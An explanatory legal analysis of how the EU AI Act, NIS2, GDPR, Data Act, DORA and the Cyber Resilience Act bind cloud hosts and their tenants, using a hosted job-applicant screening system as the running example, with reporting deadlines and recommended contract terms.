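### Is the host a provider or a deployer?

Supplying infrastructure does not by itself make a host a provider or deployer under the AI Act. The host in the recruitment example stores the applications and supplies GPUs, but it did not develop the screening system, does not sell it and does not use it to choose applicants.

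*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that hosts should be legally required to provide secure infrastructure, keep records, verify what their customers do and act against those who break the rules, which goes further than the AI Act does.

A host can still become a provider under Article 25(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A host that sold the screening system under its own brand would therefore be a provider. A host that offers its own general-purpose model has separate duties as that model's provider.

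Hosts that offer hundreds of other companies' models are harder to classify under the Act. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) describes them as influential intermediaries that do not fit easily into the simple chain the Act assumes, from model to system to deployer.

### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party whose "AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" are "used or integrated" in the high-risk system. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to this list. The agreement must specify the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. For recruitment systems, the duty applies from 2 December 2027.

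A managed AI platform is clearly a service of this kind. Its software reads the applications and trains the model, and recital 88 of the Act lists model training and retraining among the reasons providers use outside suppliers.

It is less clear whether Article 25(4) covers bare computing capacity. "Services" is a broad word, "used" is broader than "integrated", and the system cannot run without machines. But recital 88 describes inputs that the provider incorporates "into the AI system", and people would not normally call a data centre part of a CV screener, any more than they would the electricity supply. The answer may depend on what the machines do. Every time the system scores a CV, it uses the machines that store its index and run its model, but it no longer uses a machine that the company rented for ten hours of fine-tuning. Article 25(4) therefore probably covers rented machines that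 run the finished system, and less clearly covers machines that only trained it. The company should ask for the same terms in both cases, because an attacker can poison the model on either kind of machine.

#### How much can the company ask for?

Schnurr (2026) tries to define the limits of this duty in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. The paper is part of a CERRE series that received support or input from several companies. One of them, Microsoft, is a large host and would benefit from a narrow duty.

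Article 25(4) does not limit its obligations to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Schnurr argues that only these suppliers should owe the provider anything. This is practical, since a provider often doesn't know who its suppliers' suppliers are. If the recruitment company rents its GPUs through a reseller, Schnurr's approach would require the reseller to answer the company's questions and get the information from the host. But Article 25(4) doesn't require the host to answer the reseller. The company should therefore check that the reseller's contract with the host gives the reseller a right to the information.

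A supplier may also decline requests that go beyond what the provider needs to meet a specific duty. Schnurr suggests that the more a service affects the system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it. By that standard, the company could ask which of the host's staff can read its storage, but probably not for the hypervisor's source code.

Some hosts may prefer to avoid the duty. When someone else turns a company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) excuses the company from helping the new provider if it clearly ruled out that use. Article 25(4) has no such exception. Schnurr would still let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about the use and accepted it. Schnurr adds that the parties cannot waive the duty once it applies. The recruitment company should therefore read the host's terms of use before it uploads anything, and have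 the contract state that the system screens job applicants.

Information about weaknesses is the most awkward to share because an attacker could also use it. Schnurr suggests that a host could give such information to a trusted third party, who checks it and tells the provider the result. The parties can arrange this by contract. Sending the information only to an authority would be harder to reconcile with Article 25(4), which requires the host to give it to the provider.

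Article 25(5) of the Act applies trade secret protection to paragraphs 2 and 3. This looks like a numbering mistake, because paragraph 4 requires information to be shared and paragraph 3 does not. Recital 88 protects trade secrets in agreements with suppliers, so a host can probably still refuse to reveal them.

An authority may not be able to force an unwilling host to sign the written agreement described in Article 25(4). Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and Article 25(4) is not on the list. The provider, however, can be fined if its system does not meet Article 15. The company has the most leverage before its applications are on a host's machines, when it can still choose a host that accepts suitable terms.

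#### The missing guidelines

The Commission does not appear to have issued its promised guidelines on the responsibilities of the companies that contribute to an AI system (the "value chain"). It announced them on 4 December 2025 and planned to write them during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The draft guidelines of May 2026 are about which systems count as high-risk, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (*Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026)). *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list, says a consultation that ended in June also covered Article 25, but that consultation was probably on the same draft.

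The promised template for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights is also unfinished and is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, may publish voluntary model terms for supplier contracts, but it does not have to. The company should not wait for either document, because a three-year hosting contract signed today will still be running when the high-risk rules start to apply.

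### Laws that bind the host directly

#### NIS2

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to cloud and data-centre companies with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Article 21 requires them to manage the risks to their systems through measures such as access control, encryption, backups and checks on their suppliers.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets more detailed rules for these companies and applies without national legislation. For example, they must protect logs against unauthorised changes, keep backups apart from the systems they copy, check that the backups are intact and practise restoring them. These rules cover the host's own systems and do not require it to keep old versions of a tenant's training set.

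The regulation also defines which incidents a cloud host must report. One is a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data related to the service, even if it affects only one customer. If no malicious act is suspected, the host has to report compromised data only if this affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. The host must therefore file a report if an intruder in its systems changes 500 of a customer's labels, but probably doesn't have to if its own backup software restores last year's labels by mistake.

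The host sends its NIS2 incident report to a national authority or incident response team, not to the tenant. NIS2 also requires the host to tell its customers, where appropriate, about incidents likely to harm the service they receive. But a thief could copy 2 million applications without affecting the service, so the tenant cannot rely on NIS2 to find out about the theft.

#### GDPR

For personal data, the GDPR fills much of this gap. Article 32 directly requires both the company and the host, as a processor, to ensure security appropriate to the risk, including the confidentiality and integrity of their systems and the ability to restore data. This covers theft of personal data and tampering with decision logs that contain it.

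Article 28 requires a contract under which the host:

- processes the data only on the company's documented instructions
- binds its staff to confidentiality
- uses subcontractors only with the company's authorisation
- deletes or returns the data at the end, as the company chooses
- provides the information needed to show compliance, and allows audits and inspections.

If the host used the applications to train its own model without being told to, it would breach these instructions and be responsible for that use in its own right under Article 28(10). The contract should expressly prohibit this. But a contract that satisfies the GDPR does not settle whether Article 4a of the AI Act lets a host hold the bias-test data.

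Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the host must tell the company about a personal data breach "without undue delay". A breach includes accidental loss or alteration, so the restored labels could count even though nobody attacked the system. The company normally has 72 hours from when the host tells it to notify the authority, so if the host takes five days, the authority may not hear about the breach for eight days.

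#### The Data Act

The Data Act has applied since September 2025. Its rules for companies that sell cloud services also cover hosted models (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), though services built largely for one customer are exempt from some of them.

Article 32 requires hosts to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. An order from a foreign court or authority is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the host may hand over data only under certain conditions, for example that the order is specific and a court can review the host's objections. The host must then disclose as little as the order permits. It must also tell the customer first, unless the request is for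 law enforcement and needs secrecy to be effective.

This protects the hiring criteria but not the job applications, which are personal data. Article 48 of the GDPR sets a similar rule on foreign orders for those. Neither law can stop a foreign court from punishing a host that refuses, so a host with offices in both the EU and the foreign country may have to break the law in one to obey it in the other.

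The Data Act also requires the host to publish which country's jurisdiction its infrastructure falls under, so the company can at least find out which governments could order access.

#### DORA

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with hosts. If a bank uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, its contract must cover where the host stores and processes the bank's data, how the host protects the data, and how the bank gets the data back if the host goes bankrupt. If the system supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the host, and a transition period when the contract ends.

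Supervisors can also oversee the most important hosts directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The recruitment company is not a financial firm, but one of its customers may be a bank. The bank would then ask for DORA terms, which the company could promise only if its own host had agreed to similar ones.

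#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover hosting sold purely as a service. It does apply if the host sells software that customers install, such as a program that encrypts applications before upload. The product then includes any remote processing that the host designed and that the software needs in order to work.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The remaining duties, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The Commission has published practical guidance for manufacturers (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

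#### Reporting deadlines

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The host to the national authority or response team | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours, final report one month after the notification |
| GDPR | The host to the company | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | The company to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
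| DORA | The bank to its supervisor | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware, an update within 72 hours of the first report, final report one month after the update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning within 24 hours and notification within 72 hours, then a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the notification of a severe incident |
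| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider to the market surveillance authority | At most 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, less for deaths and some other grave cases |

The Commission wants to simplify this with a single entry point for reports, which it has proposed in its separate Digital Omnibus.

### What can a certificate prove?

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers. The certificate must be for the AI system itself, so one for the host's storage service would not create this presumption for the screening system.

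The EU has no cybersecurity certification scheme for cloud services yet. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, published a first draft in 2020, but governments then disagreed about whether the highest level should require hosts to be immune from foreign law. The European Commission expects the work to resume.

National and international schemes offer useful evidence but no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, publishes C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. An independent auditor reports on whether a service meets them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year, so it is much more useful to the recruitment company. C5 also has criteria for how a host handles government requests for data.

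The BSI added AIC4, a catalogue for AI cloud services, in 2021. It covers areas including data quality, bias and resistance to attacks, and assumes that the service also meets C5. AIC4 matches Articles 10 and 15 more closely than the other schemes do, but it predates the AI Act and the newer attacks on language models. It adds little on rented machines, because the tenant trains the model.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for managing information security. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system within a stated scope, but not that each control worked on the day the company trained its model.

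Before relying on any of these documents, the company should check that they cover the exact services and data centres it uses, and look for failed controls, excluded subcontractors and tasks left to the customer. If a C5 report covers 2026 and the company trains in March 2027, it needs the host's written confirmation that nothing important has changed, and then the next report once it is issued. A C5 auditor can also be the kind of trusted third party that Schnurr describes, since the auditor sees confidential details and the customer receives the findings.

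### Two proposals and the argument over sovereignty

In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, often called Cybersecurity Act 2, which is not yet law. It would let the EU and its member states act against risky suppliers in critical infrastructure, including those exposed to foreign interference. ENISA would normally have to draft a certification scheme within a year of a request, which might prevent another delay like the cloud scheme's.

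A host could also have the security of its whole organisation certified and use the certificate to show compliance with NIS2. This would spare customers some questions, but would not prove compliance with the AI Act. The certificate would also take time to become available, because the Commission intends to request the certification scheme only after the law enters into force. If that happened at the end of 2027, the draft scheme would be due around the end of 2028, a year after the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment systems.

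The Cloud and AI Development Act is also not yet law. The Commission wants it to ensure that highly critical public-sector uses run on secure cloud and AI services based in the EU. It would probably not affect a private employer's system for screening warehouse workers, but it might cover a public body with sensitive posts.

Supporters of sovereignty requirements worry about dependence as well as spying. A document published by the Council of the EU describes a heavy dependence on a few cloud companies from outside the EU. A version from the Austrian Parliament adds that EU companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. If a foreign government ordered these hosts to hand over data or cut off customers, European organisations would have few alternatives.

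Opponents reply that ownership is a poor measure of security. A small European host may patch more slowly than a large American one, and it probably uses American processors and software too. If it has a US subsidiary, it may have to obey American orders. The same Council document reports that the EU lacks data-centre capacity, which supporters see as a reason to build more. Until that capacity is built, strict rules could raise prices and leave customers with fewer GPUs.

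The market figures show that Europe depends on foreign hosts, but not that those hosts protect data less well. Sovereignty rules make most sense for public services that could not survive a cut-off, and for sensitive data that the host must process in readable form. For stored data, the recruitment company can get much of the same protection by keeping the encryption key away from the host. It should also keep a copy of its data and model with a second host, since the key won't help if the first host cuts off access.

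### What to write into the contract

The largest hosts usually offer standard terms that a small company can rarely negotiate, but the company can still compare several hosts' terms and pay for a higher level of service. Under Article 13 of the Data Act, some unfair terms about data are not binding if one side imposed them. These include a term that frees a host from liability for intentional acts or gross negligence.

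The GDPR gives the company the right to audit and inspect the host, but hosts may try to provide only reports. A reasonable compromise is an annual Type 2 report, written answers within ten working days, and an inspection after a serious incident or a failed control. The audit right should also cover subcontractors and continue for some time after the contract ends. The company should regularly receive copies of the host's logs.

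**Incident notice.** "Without undue delay" is too vague for a contract. The company could ask for notice within 24 hours of discovery, sent to a contact who answers at weekends, even if the host does not yet know the cause. The notice should name the affected data sets, the accounts involved and the earliest possible date of the intrusion. The company needs that date to choose a clean version to restore. The notice requirement should also cover accidental changes and non-personal data, such as the hiring criteria. Schnurr also recommends that suppliers share information about serious incidents found in other customers' AI systems.

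**Deletion at exit.** The Data Act lets a host require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The transition that follows is limited to 30 days, which the host can extend to at most seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which the host must erase it. If the company gives notice on 1 March, it could finish moving by 31 May and retrieve remaining files until 30 June. From 12 January 2027, hosts may no longer charge for switching.

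When the company leaves the host, it may be unable to take a model fine-tuned from the host's own closed model, because the right to export excludes the host's trade secrets and intellectual property. The contract should require the host to delete the fine-tuned part, along with saved copies, vectors and backups. Before the deletion, the company has to export its logs and the evidence behind its technical documentation, because it must still keep them after it leaves.

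The following table shows how the work is divided if the recruitment company rents machines. On a managed platform, the host also runs the training program and would have to supply evidence about it.

| Control | Who operates it | Evidence from the host | Provision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from other tenants | Host | Type 2 report and a description of how it separates storage, memory and GPUs | AI Act Article 15(5), NIS2 Article 21 |
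| Limits on the host's administrators | Host | Log of each time its staff opened the company's storage | GDPR Articles 28 and 32 |
| Permission to change the training set | Company sets it, host's software enforces it | Permission settings and a log of changes | AI Act Articles 10 and 15(5) |
| Hash check before training | Company | Attestation report, if the machine supports it | AI Act Articles 10 and 15(5) |
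| Encryption and keys | Company manages the key, host encrypts the disks | Log of key requests | GDPR Article 32 |
| Urgent security fixes | Host for its own layer, company for its own software | Dates on which it learned of each serious flaw and fixed it | AI Act Article 15(5), NIS2 Article 21 |
| Clean old versions | Company chooses them, host stores them | Retention settings and the result of a practice restoration | AI Act Article 15(5), GDPR Article 32 |
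| Decision logs | Company, with the employers for logs they control | Export of the stored logs and proof that nobody edited them | AI Act Articles 12 and 19 |
| Incident notice | Host tells the company, company tells the authorities | Notice within 24 hours, then a report on the cause | GDPR Article 33, AI Act Article 73 |
| Foreign government requests | Host | Notice before disclosure where lawful, and yearly figures | Data Act Article 32, GDPR Article 48 |
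| Audit | Company or its auditor | Reports, written answers and access for inspections | GDPR Article 28, AI Act Article 25(4) |
| Deletion at exit | Host deletes, company checks | Signed record of each copy, the date and the erasure method | GDPR Article 28, Data Act Article 25 |
| Bias-test data | Company, on its own machine | None, because the host does not hold them | AI Act Article 4a |
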